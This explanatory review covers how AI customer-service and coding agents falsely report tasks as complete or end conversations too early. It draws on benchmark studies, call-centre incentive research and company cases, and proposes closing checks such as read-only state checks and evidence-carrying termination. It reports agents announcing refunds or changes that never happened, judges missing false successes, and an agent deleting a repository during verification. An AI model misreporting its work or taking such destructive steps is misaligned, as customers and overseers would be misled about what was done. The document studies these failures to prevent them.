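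The AUROC gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is a fairer comparison of Advani's best judge and classifier than their catch rates, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are in a sample. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations that each method ranked most suspicious, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because false successes were much more common in the judge's sample. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of its sample were false successes. The same arithmetic gives about 45% for the judge's sample. At that rate, reviewing a tenth of the sample can't catch much more than a fifth of the false successes, however good the judge is.

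### What models report in the middle of a task

Wang and colleagues also tested what agents say about their progress before the closing message. They added a rule to τ²-bench's telecom tasks requiring every message to the customer to end with a tag naming the stage of the task. The agent could say that it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished.

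They found the right answer by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the test and reading the resulting state. This method can't distinguish an agent that is gathering information from one that is ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks mostly ignored the rule. The table gives the share of correct tags for five of the seven that followed it.

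| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The older GPT models were nearly always wrong when a task was partly done. Most of their errors were tags for a stage the task had already left, such as "ready to act" after the agent had acted. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, these tags made up 82% to 90% of the errors. The other 10% to 18% were premature claims that the task was finished.

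GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes at this stage, but it recognised a finished task less than half the time. Claude Opus 5, which Wang and colleagues tested on most of the same tasks, showed a similar pattern. It was correct 94.7% of the time when the task was partly done and 63.6% of the time when it was finished. When the newest models were wrong about a finished task, they always named an earlier stage. On this measure, the newest models tested are more likely to understate their progress than overstate it.

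Some of that caution looks reasonable for a service agent. On tasks that end in a handover, the scoring counts the transfer as completion, but the customer's phone is still broken. GPT-6 Astra had 18 opportunities to use the "finished" tag after a transfer and never did. On the other tasks, it never used the tag before the customer had said something like "it works now". Wang and colleagues detected those confirmations with a keyword search, so they don't claim that caution is the cause.

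The two newest GPT models in the table sometimes or always wrapped their replies in a data format that the scoring program could not read. The table gives their scores after Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper. Without that step, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, so a company's software could have missed all of its accurate reports.

### When part of the work belongs to someone else

Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 short scenarios about scheduling and customer support, because researchers can't choose what the agent sees at each moment in telecom conversations. They stopped each scenario at fixed points and asked for a report.

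In one experiment, agents that had done only the first of two steps wrongly reported the task as complete in 6.2% of responses. When the researchers took away the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it, the rate rose to 64.4%, although the second step still had not been done. The rate rose for all nine models, by between 9 and 88 percentage points. In a follow-up on eight of them, each of the two changes raised the rate on its own.

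A model may take "complete" to mean that it has nothing left to do. That reading is defensible inside a company's software, but a customer would not share it. If a shop's agent can issue refunds but only a separate delivery system can change addresses, the agent might tell a customer that "everything is taken care of" once it has done its own part, even though her parcel will still go to her old flat.

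Wang and colleagues found that asking a model again about an unfinished task it had reported as complete did not correct the error. They asked six models directly which stage such tasks had reached, and all 820 answers were "complete". When the earlier wrong tag was deleted from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. When a model had only left out its tag, the same question produced the right stage 98% of the time, but all of those cases came from an early stage, where the agent was still waiting for information, and were probably easier.

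False completion was much less common when the agents ran tasks from start to finish. In one such trial with eight models, the controlling program stopped when a model reported completion or left out the required tag. Premature reports of completion ended 1.6% of the runs, and missing tags ended 22.7%. Missing tags were the bigger problem for the program's owner, but a false report would probably be worse for a customer, who would have no reason to write back.

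### Correct records, broken procedure

Advani studied conversations that τ-bench's successor had marked as failures. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined the ones marked as successes, on the original τ-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task, then had GPT-5 act as an LLM judge and look for broken rules. The judge checked whether the agent had:

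- followed the company's policy
- described that policy correctly
- done what it said it had done
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered every question

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when a success had to pass all six. Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%, which moved Mistral from ahead of Kimi to behind it.

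These percentages treat every violation alike. An agent loses the whole point whether it invents a refund policy or skips a minor question. Only the third check measures how often customers get a false report. Over all conversations, successful or not, the judge found claims that did not match the agent's actions in 1% of GPT-5's retail conversations and 7% of its airline ones. For Kimi the figures were 3% and 4%, and for Mistral 7% and 21%. These rates are in roughly the same range as Advani's one in ten, which came from different models and a different method.

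GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry out an action after the customer agreed to it, then never called the tool. Such a conversation can still pass a check that looks only at the database's final state, because that state sometimes matches the answer key anyway. In some cases the simulated customer was at fault because it said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no chance to act. Either way, the customer wrongly believed the action would be done.

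Cao and colleagues used a language model to find these faults, which seems to conflict with Advani's results on judges. Their checks included a manual review of 150 of the model's assessments, which confirmed 89%, and a review of all 131 flagged airline successes, which confirmed 94% to 95%. These checks show that the judge was usually right when it flagged something, but they provide much less evidence about how many violations it missed. Missing false successes was the weakness of Advani's judges. Cao's judge also had to identify the turn where something went wrong, which is a more concrete task than giving an overall verdict.

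### Stopping early without a false claim

An agent can also openly abandon a task. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight combinations of a model and an agent program. Each agent was supposed to work alone from the first idea to a finished report. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis and described how it could be tested, then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It had run no experiment and had stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds.

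That message accurately listed what the agent had done, but the agent had treated the first stage of the job as the end. In a chat, a person could have replied "go on", but nobody was there to reply. This is a clear case of premature closure, and a detector that looks for false claims would not catch it.

Such early exits were uncommon in the study. Fei and colleagues sorted 12,712 faults into 45 types, and stopping early and two other kinds of failure to change plan together made up only about 3% of the faults. Much more often, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and then delivered the original conclusion anyway, as happened in 82.5% of the 800 runs. Writing research reports is different from handling refunds, but this result is a reason not to assume that an agent will act on a problem it notices before closing.

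In the same study, a model judge that read only the transcript agreed moderately well with human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) A judge that could open the agent's files and run its code reached 0.75, but it also had more detailed instructions, so access to the files may not explain all of the improvement.

Agents on long computer tasks sometimes stop when they are nearly done. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which gives partial credit, recorded 124 runs in which the agent quit before its time ran out. In 14 of them, the agent had earned at least three quarters of the credit but failed the final check. Seven models stopped short on the same task, each with roughly 20 minutes left that it could have used to check its work.

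### Does rewarding completion cause this?

None of the studies so far can show whether rewarding completed tasks causes these false reports, because they tested finished models without varying how they were trained. An agent trained on a careless completion metric would be expected to make false claims such as "your refund has been processed," but such claims could also come from misreading a tool result or imitating the many human service conversations that end with good news. The large differences between models show that something in their design or training matters, but the studies don't identify what it is.

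GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, reports finished tasks as unfinished, which suggests that training for completion does not always push agents to overstate their progress. This evidence may be weak, however, because researchers added the stage tag for a test and the model's developer probably never rewarded it.

Published training rewards show how the incentive can arise. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward of up to 1 for a completed task and at most 0.3 for partial progress. Runs of more than 12 steps earn less. An agent that escalates a solvable task too early loses the completion reward, and one that correctly stops on an impossible task gets no credit for stopping. The test's own evaluator decides whether a task is complete, so an agent earns nothing by merely claiming success. The paper uses separate rules to teach agents when to stop and does not present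 its results as evidence that they learned this from the reward.

Changing the reward can also fail to improve an agent's decisions about when to stop. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trained a model that had to write down its beliefs before each action. Rewarding only the accuracy of those beliefs did not teach it when to keep investigating and when to answer. An agent can apparently learn to judge the state of a task without learning to act on that judgement.

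The most direct evidence comes from image generation. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to draw a picture, inspect it, and either edit it or mark it as done. It compared two rewards, with the same starting model and prompts.

The first reward subtracted 0.5 when the model declared a wrong image done and added nothing when it declared a correct one done. A model that was 90% sure an image was correct would still lose 0.05 on average by stopping, so stopping broke even only when the model was certain. The second reward added a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already right, which lowered the break-even point to 50% confidence.

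The model trained on the second reward learned to stop too soon. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong images that it had declared done. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% under the first reward.

This is evidence that a reward for finishing can cause early endings, even when success is verified. The bonus went only to images that a checker had confirmed as correct, so the model could not earn it by bluffing. It stopped early because a fairly good chance of the bonus was worth the risk of the penalty. A company that pays only for verified resolutions could create the same incentive if the agent's penalty for a wrong closure is too small.

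The experiment is small, however. It used one random seed, so some of the three-point difference in accuracy may be luck, and it changed two parts of the reward at once. It also tested an image model rather than an agent that could mislead a customer. A direct test for customer service would train the same agent twice, once on assumed resolutions and once on state checks, and count each version's false successes.

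## What customer-service records show

Nobody appears to have published that comparison for an AI agent, but economists have run similar ones on phone staff. Some earned money for each counted success and others earned a flat wage, and the economists then checked what the successes were worth.

### Paying people for counted successes

For *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers* (2016), Gallen, Gallen and colleagues employed 30 people to call past donors to a large US charity. Donors pledged an amount over the phone instead of paying, and the charity then mailed them a card and a return envelope. Some callers earned $10 an hour, while others earned a commission, in most versions 60% of the amount they reported as pledged.

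Paying callers commission raised pledges by about 50% but did not increase the donations the charity received. When the researchers excluded outliers, donations were 17% lower for callers on commission, though this decrease is less certain than the lack of an increase.

Recordings of the calls help explain the gap. Commission nearly doubled rule-breaking, and one forbidden tactic was to offer a reluctant donor a pledge card for $20 so that they could decide later. This closely resembles an assumed resolution, because the caller could end the call politely and count a pledge even though the donor had committed to nothing.

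Rule-breaking was still uncommon. Callers pushed reluctant donors in 2.5% of the calls that got through, and an ordinary office might see less of this because Gallen and colleagues had deliberately kept supervision loose. But rule-breaking did spread among callers, who were 60% more likely to ask the wrong person in a household for money when incentives had led their colleagues to do so.

*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a similar effect in a field experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers according to their performance relative to each other increased output compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers.

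Callers can also invent successes. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, studied a fundraising company with 16 call centres that paid staff partly by the number of successful calls. To discourage invented pledges, the company rang back a sample of donors and deducted the bad pledges from each caller's pay.

For the experiment, the company increased these checks from 10% to 25% of pledges, and at four sites it varied how many of the bad results it reported to callers and their supervisors. Neither group knew about the change. A pledge was suspicious if, for example, the phone number was disconnected or the donor denied having promised anything. After a week in which staff at a site heard of no bad results, suspicious pledges rose by about 3 for every 100 verified ones, from an average of 2.

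Many employees didn't take advantage of the chance to cheat. At the site that began with no visible checks, 16 of the 39 employees in the sample had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. At the other three sites, 10% to 33% did. A company that hires people gets a mix of characters, including some who stay honest when cheating carries no penalty. It can't rely on that mix when it deploys many copies of one model, because they all have the same training.

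In fundraising, unlike customer service, the person on the phone has no problem to solve. Records from a small call centre at an Israeli bank are closer to the case of the shop. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) examines every call the centre received in 1999. From January to October, 7% of conversations with employees lasted less than ten seconds. The manager found that the main cause was employees hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The bank acted in October, and the share fell to 2% in the last two months of the year.

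The bank's employees answered roughly 300,000 calls in those first ten months, so a five-percentage-point difference amounts to around 15,000 customers if hang-ups caused all of it. Each hang-up would have improved the employee's figures on a report of calls handled or average call length. But employees at this bank hung up to get rest, and the paper doesn't say that the bank paid them by call length. Brown and colleagues, who specialize in the field, add that such hang-ups often result from incentives that overemphasize short calls or the number of calls handled, but their data don't test this.

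The closest evidence on withheld handovers comes from *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, an online experiment in which participants played call-centre employees. They received a bonus for each request they resolved and in some cases paid a penalty for transferring one. These incentives generally worked well, but participants overreacted to the transfer penalty and kept more requests than they should have. A company that fines its staff, or marks down its AI agent, for asking for help risks the same result. The customers were virtual, so the experiment can't measure how annoyed real customers would have been.

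There is weaker evidence for the opposite fault, transferring callers needlessly. ICMI's *Expert's Angle*, an advice column from a call-centre trade body, warns that staff who receive bonuses for satisfaction scores may be too quick to transfer difficult callers, but it gives no data.

*Making the Right Call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2024) describes a Dutch phone company that rewarded employees for customer satisfaction. It introduced quarterly bonuses of up to 12% of wages, based on how likely customers were to recommend the company after a call. The company surveyed a random sample of customers, and employees could not tell which calls it would check, so they could not use the easiest way to cheat, treating only the surveyed customers well.

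The bonuses had no effect on average. More skilled employees earned better ratings without slowing down, while less skilled ones spent longer on each call and did not improve their ratings. Neither the ratings nor the call times show signs that employees rushed customers off the phone. The study compares employees who could earn the individual bonus with others who could not, such as temporary staff, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

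None of these studies reports how often customers had to call again about the same problem, which is probably the most important number for understanding hang-ups and premature closures.

### Customers who leave without saying so

A company may not know whether the customer was still there when a chat ended. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who typed a question, waited for an employee and gave up without closing the chat window. When an employee became free, the system assigned them a customer who had already left.

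The records don't show whether a customer silently abandoned the chat before getting an answer or read the employee's answer, found it useful and never replied. In both cases, the chat contains a question from the customer followed only by messages from the company. Across 17 Western companies, the share of conversations that fit this pattern ranged from 3% to 70%, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper limits on silent abandonment, because some of the customers did get their answer.

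Castellanos and colleagues obtained 332,978 conversations with human staff from a US telecommunications company, all from May 2017. They read and sorted 650 of the ambiguous chats by hand, then used most of these to train a classifier that sorted the rest.

| What the customer did | Share of conversations | How the company counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with an employee | 70.5% | Served |
| Received an answer and never replied | about 11.8% | Served |
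| Left the queue silently | 12.6% | Served |
| Left the queue by closing the app | 5.1% | Abandoned |

The company believed 5.1% of its customers gave up, but the estimate is 17.7%. In testing, the classifier recognized 85% of the silent departures and wrongly flagged 24% of served customers. Correcting for these errors lowers the total to about 16%, still three times the company's figure. The company also underestimated how long people waited before giving up, putting it at 7.3 minutes instead of 15.9.

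An AI agent answers at once, so its customers have no queue to abandon. The same gap in the records appears later, when a customer stops replying after the agent's answer. At the phone company, roughly half of the silences came from people who had received help and half from people who had left. There is no reason to expect the same split after an AI agent's answer, but the phone company's records show that silence can be an unreliable sign of whether a customer was helped.

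A company that uses AI agents also has less reason to look for silent departures, because an agent can wait for an absent customer at almost no cost. At the phone company, these departures took up 15.3% of human employees' capacity, or about $5,457 per employee per year, which gave the company a good reason to look for them.

Automated phone menus had this problem long before language models. Castellanos and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Carmeli and colleagues that 17% of customers abandoned one such menu without being served. Brown and colleagues report that 65% of customers at the Israeli bank completed their service in the menu, where they could check a balance or make simple transactions. That figure seems to be a containment rate, based on calls that ended in the menu without a request for an employee. Many of those callers surely did complete their service, but some may have given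 up.

### Chats that close too early

The most direct estimate of premature closure uses data from a US food-delivery company. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026) analyses 70,662 chats from late 2021 between customers and human staff, who could use replies suggested by an AI system. The company's software closed 27.3% of the chats automatically. Companies typically do this when a customer has been inactive for a set time, because an open chat limits how many others an employee can take.

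The study estimates that the system closed 19% of all the chats prematurely. The data had no customer identifiers, so the researchers could not simply look for people who came back. They worked up to the estimate in several steps:

1. They found 436 chats in which the customer began by complaining that an earlier chat had cut off or timed out.
2. They matched 96 of these by hand to an earlier chat within the previous hour, about the same issue and at the same stage.
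3. They trained a classifier to give each chat a probability of belonging to this verified group.
4. They assumed that every premature closure was equally likely to end up in the group. The classifier's average score on verified cases it had not seen in training then estimates that likelihood, which came out at about 0.7%.
5. They divided the scores of the remaining chats by this figure and averaged them, which gave 19%.

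The standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 30%. The assumption in the fourth step adds uncertainty that this interval doesn't include. To enter the verified group, a customer had to return within the hour, blame the system and mention enough detail for a match. People who do all that probably differ from people who give up, and their chats may differ too.

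If 19% of chats were closed prematurely and the software was responsible for all of those closures, as the paper's wording suggests, it cut off a customer in about seven of every ten chats it closed. That seems high for a rule that waits for silence, which is another reason to treat 19% as a rough estimate. The firmest number is the 436 complaints, which set a minimum of 0.6% of chats, though the true share is very likely higher.

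Without relying on a model, the study also found that only 5,145 chats, about 7%, ended with a clear sign from the customer that the problem was solved, such as thanks or a "no" when asked if they needed anything else. In nearly all the others, the conversation alone didn't show whether the problem had been solved. A company would have recorded a very low success rate from these chats if it counted only confirmed resolutions, and a very high one if it counted silence as success.

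Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov also tested ways to predict whether a chat had really finished. A small language model trained on the company's own conversations did best, ahead of methods that used only the timing of messages. Two larger general-purpose models, Llama 3 and Phi-3, performed poorly when prompted without such training. Both are now old, so this result may not hold for current models.

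### When a chatbot stands in front of the queue

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), Kagan, Dada and Hathaway asked 400 people to recall a recent experience with a chatbot or a human employee.

| | Chatbot | Human employee |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The ranges cover two rounds of the survey. The difference in resolution is large, but it doesn't compare like with like. People may bring different problems to each, and they may remember a chatbot's failures better than its successes. The survey also doesn't separate the ways in which failed chats ended. A chatbot that can't help and immediately transfers the customer to an employee would count as a failure, just like one that closes the chat.

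In the experiments that followed, participants with a request to resolve could either wait in line for a person who always succeeded or use a chatbot immediately. The chatbot had a known probability of failing, and if it failed, they had to wait for a person. The waits were real, and participants received a fixed payment on completion.

Trying the chatbot first is faster on average when the time it takes, plus the chance it fails multiplied by the wait afterwards, is less than the wait for a person. For example, if the wait for a person is ten minutes, before or after trying the chatbot, and the chatbot takes two minutes and fails half the time, trying it first takes seven minutes on average and saves three.

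Participants chose the chatbot much less often than expected from this arithmetic, even when the researchers removed every mention of bots and people and made the two options look identical. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion and attribute it to a dislike of uncertain waiting times and a dislike of being passed from one stage to another. Participants who knew that the first stage was a bot chose it even less often, but mainly when the waits were long.

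In the standard version of the experiments, the chatbot truthfully reported whether it could handle a request. In another version, it always offered a solution, which might be wrong. When waits were short, participants used the honest chatbot more than the other one. Honesty made no clear difference when waits were long, though telling people the average total time still increased use. The experiments measured which route people chose, so they don't show what customers do after a chatbot has misled them.

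Every participant whose chatbot failed was also certain to reach a person who would solve the problem. Real customers have no such guarantee. If they expect the chatbot to keep them from an employee, they may be more reluctant than participants were in the laboratory, and have better reason to be.

Survey data in *Customer Service Operations* (2026) suggest that customers strongly dislike "cold" transfers, where the next person receives no context, and that these are more common than "warm" ones. Records count a cold transfer as a handover even though the customer has to explain everything again.

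Customers' dislike of chatbots is not evidence that the bots end conversations badly. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) reports research in which customers reacted badly to bots even when the bots performed as well as people. Castelo, one of the researchers, also complained that many bots of the time didn't help with most questions and "often just transfer you to a human". Transferring the customer is the right way to end the conversation when a bot can't help.

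### After companies automate

The best evidence that AI has improved customer service comes from tools that assist employees. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support employees at a software company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats. Employees with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, the least experienced improved most, and customers asked for a manager less often. A person still decided when each chat was over, so the result can't be applied to AI agents that decide this themselves.

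The crucial data on agents that work alone don't seem to be public. A convincing study would follow customers with similar problems before and after automation, or randomly assign them to an agent or an employee, and count how many came back through any channel. It would also need to distinguish customers the agent failed to help from those whose conversations it ended while help was still possible. Vendors and their clients hold the records for such a study, but the rates they publish, such as Fin's 76%, don't measure these outcomes.

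Researchers who need detailed call data still use records that are more than twenty years old. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the effects of changes in a company, simulates a contact centre using records from two banks, one set from 1999 and the other from 2001 to 2003. The simulator includes a probability that an answered call leads to a repeat contact, but the effects of introducing AI are assumptions. The use of such old records suggests that good newer data are hard to get, though it doesn't prove that they are unavailable.

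Complaints to public bodies are more recent, but they rarely come with the totals needed to calculate a complaint rate. In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, which estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers stuck in "doom loops" of repeated, unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. Many of those chatbots followed simple rules, so the report is now mostly useful as historical evidence that failing to transfer customers to a person was a recognized problem before companies used language models for customer service.

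The China Consumers Association recorded similar complaints in the first half of 2026, according to *The AI service paradox* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. Consumers mainly complained that they struggled to reach a person and could not trust what the AI told them. One woman spent more than an hour trying to return a purchase, partly because the button for reaching a human was so faint that she could hardly see it. When she got a person on the phone, they settled the matter in a few sentences.

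A chatbot promised another customer a compensation coupon within 24 hours. The coupon never came, and an employee told the customer that the AI's response "does not count". Of these complaints, this one is the closest to a false success, because the customer left the chat believing that the company had agreed to send a coupon. The others are mostly about agents that were unhelpful or hard to get past. The article gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how common either problem is.

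Some people stop calling, so service records don't capture them. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, quotes an anonymous comment to New York City officials from a pharmacy customer who spent over four minutes yelling at an automated phone system just to leave a message. The customer said they would rather sit in traffic for three hours than return such a call. One anonymous comment is very weak evidence.

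### Two companies that changed course

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized, and admitted that its assessment had not considered all the relevant business factors.

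This episode shows that the bank misjudged how many employees it needed, though people often cite it as proof that the bot failed. Calls could have risen because the bot sent people away with their problems unsolved and they called again, or for reasons unrelated to the bot. The bank published no figures on repeat calls that would distinguish between the two, and nothing in the episode shows how the bot ended its calls.

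Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. Klarna also said that customers finished their errands in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

Klarna's figure for repeat inquiries is useful evidence here because closing conversations too early should increase repeat inquiries. If it is accurate, it counts against the idea that automation must make endings worse. But Klarna did not explain how it identified repeat inquiries, over what period it counted them, or whether it included customers who switched to another channel. The assistant may also have received easier requests, which would make its speed and satisfaction score look better.

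In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept using the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 in the first announcement, and had saved $60 million.

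These statements are compatible. An assistant can handle most simple requests well while customers with harder ones struggle to reach a person, and an average satisfaction score may hide those customers' difficulties. Siemiatkowski's remark went against the company's earlier publicity, but he did not say that the assistant closed conversations early, and Klarna has not published data that would show whether it did.

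In June 2026, Parloa, a company that sells AI service agents, published a survey of 1,001 US adults. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 25.9% named a bot that doesn't understand them as their biggest frustration, slightly more than the 22.8% who named long hold times. About 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, though Parloa has a commercial interest in that result.

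The survey is evidence that many people find bots unhelpful, but it has no data on bots ending conversations early. The headline also overstates the results, which are about what people said they would do. More than half of respondents said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. This is the most relevant result, because some of them may leave without typing a complaint.

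## What to check and say before closing

A customer who leaves in silence may believe that everything is settled, so the agent's last messages have to be right the first time. A good ending takes six steps, in this order:

1. List everything the customer has asked for, including requests she made in passing.
2. Run a state check on each request, after the last change to the records.
3. Tell her what was done and what was not.
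4. Ask whether there is something else she needs.
5. Say what happens next, by when, and how she can come back.
6. Close once she has agreed, or has had a fair chance to reply.

If the second step turns up a request the agent can still meet, the agent should work on it before reporting anything. If the customer raises something new at the fourth step, the agent should start the list again. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on real customers, and the evidence for the separate steps varies a lot in quality.

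Take the customer with the coat. Suppose the agent has issued her refund, but the shop's system rejected the new address because the warehouse has already packed her other order. A bad closing message would be:

> Great news! Your $120 refund has been processed and your details are up to date. You're all set. Have a lovely day!

A good one would be:

> I've issued the $120 refund for your coat. It shows as pending, and the money should reach your card by Friday. I couldn't change the address on your other order because the warehouse has already packed it. It is still going to 14 Mill Road. A colleague can stop the parcel before 6 pm today. Shall I put you through? If you'd rather come back later, you can reply in this chat without having to explain it again.

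In the good message, the agent doesn't yet ask whether she needs anything else, because one of her requests is still open and the question would distract from it. The agent can ask once she has decided what to do about the parcel.

Each statement in it also rests on something the agent can look up.

| Statement | What the agent needs to have read |
|---|---|
| The refund is issued and pending | A $120 refund recorded against the coat order |
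| The money should arrive by Friday | The shop's usual time for card refunds |
| The parcel is going to 14 Mill Road | The other order, read after the failed change |
| A colleague can stop it until 6 pm | The shop's rule for packed orders |
| She won't have to explain again | Whether a reopened chat keeps its history |

The last statement is the easiest to write without checking. If each new chat with the shop starts without the earlier conversation, the agent shouldn't promise that a returning customer can continue where they stopped.

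### Reading the right record

*τ-Voice* (2026), a test of agents that speak with customers, describes a very similar failure. A simulated caller wanted a new address on two unsent orders and in her customer profile, and also wanted to exchange a puzzle. The agent changed only the profile, told her that it had changed the orders too, and let the call end without making the exchange. A state check has to read the orders that are about to ship, because a search of the shop's system for the new address would have found it in the profile and passed the agent.

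A customer can be satisfied when the task is incomplete, so satisfaction can't replace checking. *GAUGE* (2026), which examines how far automated ratings of service agents can be trusted, describes a simulated customer who asked for all his pending T-shirt orders to be changed to purple. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right but left one pending order unchanged. It announced that both changes had gone through, and the customer left satisfied. The conversation scored 7 out of 7 on two automated ratings and 5.5 from a panel of people.

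The assistant should also check the result after its last change. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, although the final file differed from every version the model had run. A service agent makes the same mistake if it reads an order, changes it again and then reports what it read before that change.

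Asking an agent to look over its own work at the end seems to achieve little. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. Reopening the work and asking the model to inspect its changes raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 0.7 percentage points on one coding test and 0.5 on another. A separate reviewer that started afresh and could run its own checks before reporting back added 5.9 to 9.5 points on the first test and 3.9 to 6.6 on the second. It raised costs by 13% to 25% on the first test and by at most 4% on the second. Flatly rejecting the model's first attempt to finish added 2 to 6 points but raised costs by about 50% or more.

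Those figures come from software tasks, and a refund is much quicker to check than a program. In one run from the study, Qwen3.7-Max, which had instructions to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and then failed a task that it had passed without the instructions. A shop's service agent could make a similar mistake if it checked a refund by calling the refund tool again, which might pay the customer twice. State checks should therefore only read data, without changing it.

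*StateAct* (2026), a design for agents that operate computers, starts a separate checker when the agent tries to finish. The checker gets the original instructions and access to the machine, but its editing tools are blocked. It never sees the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent made. If something is missing, the agent goes back to fix it, at most three times.

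A shop could copy this by giving the checker the customer's messages and the order records, but not the agent's replies. Then confident closings like "your refund is on its way", the kind that misled the judges in Advani's study, can't sway the checker. But the checker would also miss any promises the agent had made, such as a coupon, so a shop that wanted those checked would need to list them separately.

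### Claiming no more than the check supports

An agent can take an action and then overstate what it achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes this gap between the action and the broader outcome that the report claims. It recommends that reports state what the actions establish, with the evidence, and list pending checks separately. For example, until the warehouse confirms a change of address, an agent can safely say "I've sent your new address to the warehouse" but not "your parcel will go to your new flat".

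Teams with limited time should check claims of completion first. Nine of the final reports that *AgentSWE* examined lacked support, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The sample is small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

An agent may also claim completion too early. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, found agents that announced a completed action before the tool had returned a result, without calling the tool, or after the tool had reported something else. A tool call leaves an awkward pause on the phone, which makes it tempting to say "that's done for you." Saying "I'm changing that now, one moment" fills the pause equally well without claiming that the change is complete.

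Refunds are harder to handle because they take days to finish. Under *ADF-EA* (2026), an agent can't claim a task is complete just because it has stopped working. Current evidence must cover every goal, no obligation can be unresolved, and no action still under way can be capable of undoing the result. Taken literally, these rules would prevent the agent from calling the refund complete until the money arrived, so the chat would have to stay open until Friday. A shop can avoid this by defining the agent's task as issuing the refund. The agent can then close the chat, as long as it says "issued and pending" and not "refunded".

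Putting all this in the agent's instructions is probably not enough. When an impatient caller in *VAmoS Bench* tried to skip a required offer, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly, because they did not keep to the required order of steps under pressure. A customer in a hurry could disrupt a closing checklist in the same way. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies programs that decide whether an agent may finish, advises putting every requirement into the program itself, because a requirement that appears only in the prompt relies on an agent that may not comply. It also advises testing such programs on faults that their authors did not write. Some of the programs it studied passed work that had kept its structure but lost its content. A closing form with "done" in every field would have the same fault.

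### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, worked out such a program in detail. In Evidence-Carrying Termination, or ECT, the agent can propose to finish, but a fixed program decides whether it may. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, someone else writes a trusted list of the claims that a complete answer must contain. The list also says which records count as evidence for each claim, how many are needed, and which calculations the agent may use.
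2. While the agent works, the system logs every tool result, along with the call that produced it, what it concerns and whether it succeeded. The log stores digital fingerprints of this material, so that a later mismatch shows up.
3. When the agent wants to finish, it submits a certificate. For each required claim, the certificate gives a value, the log entries that support it and the calculation, if any, that leads from one to the other.
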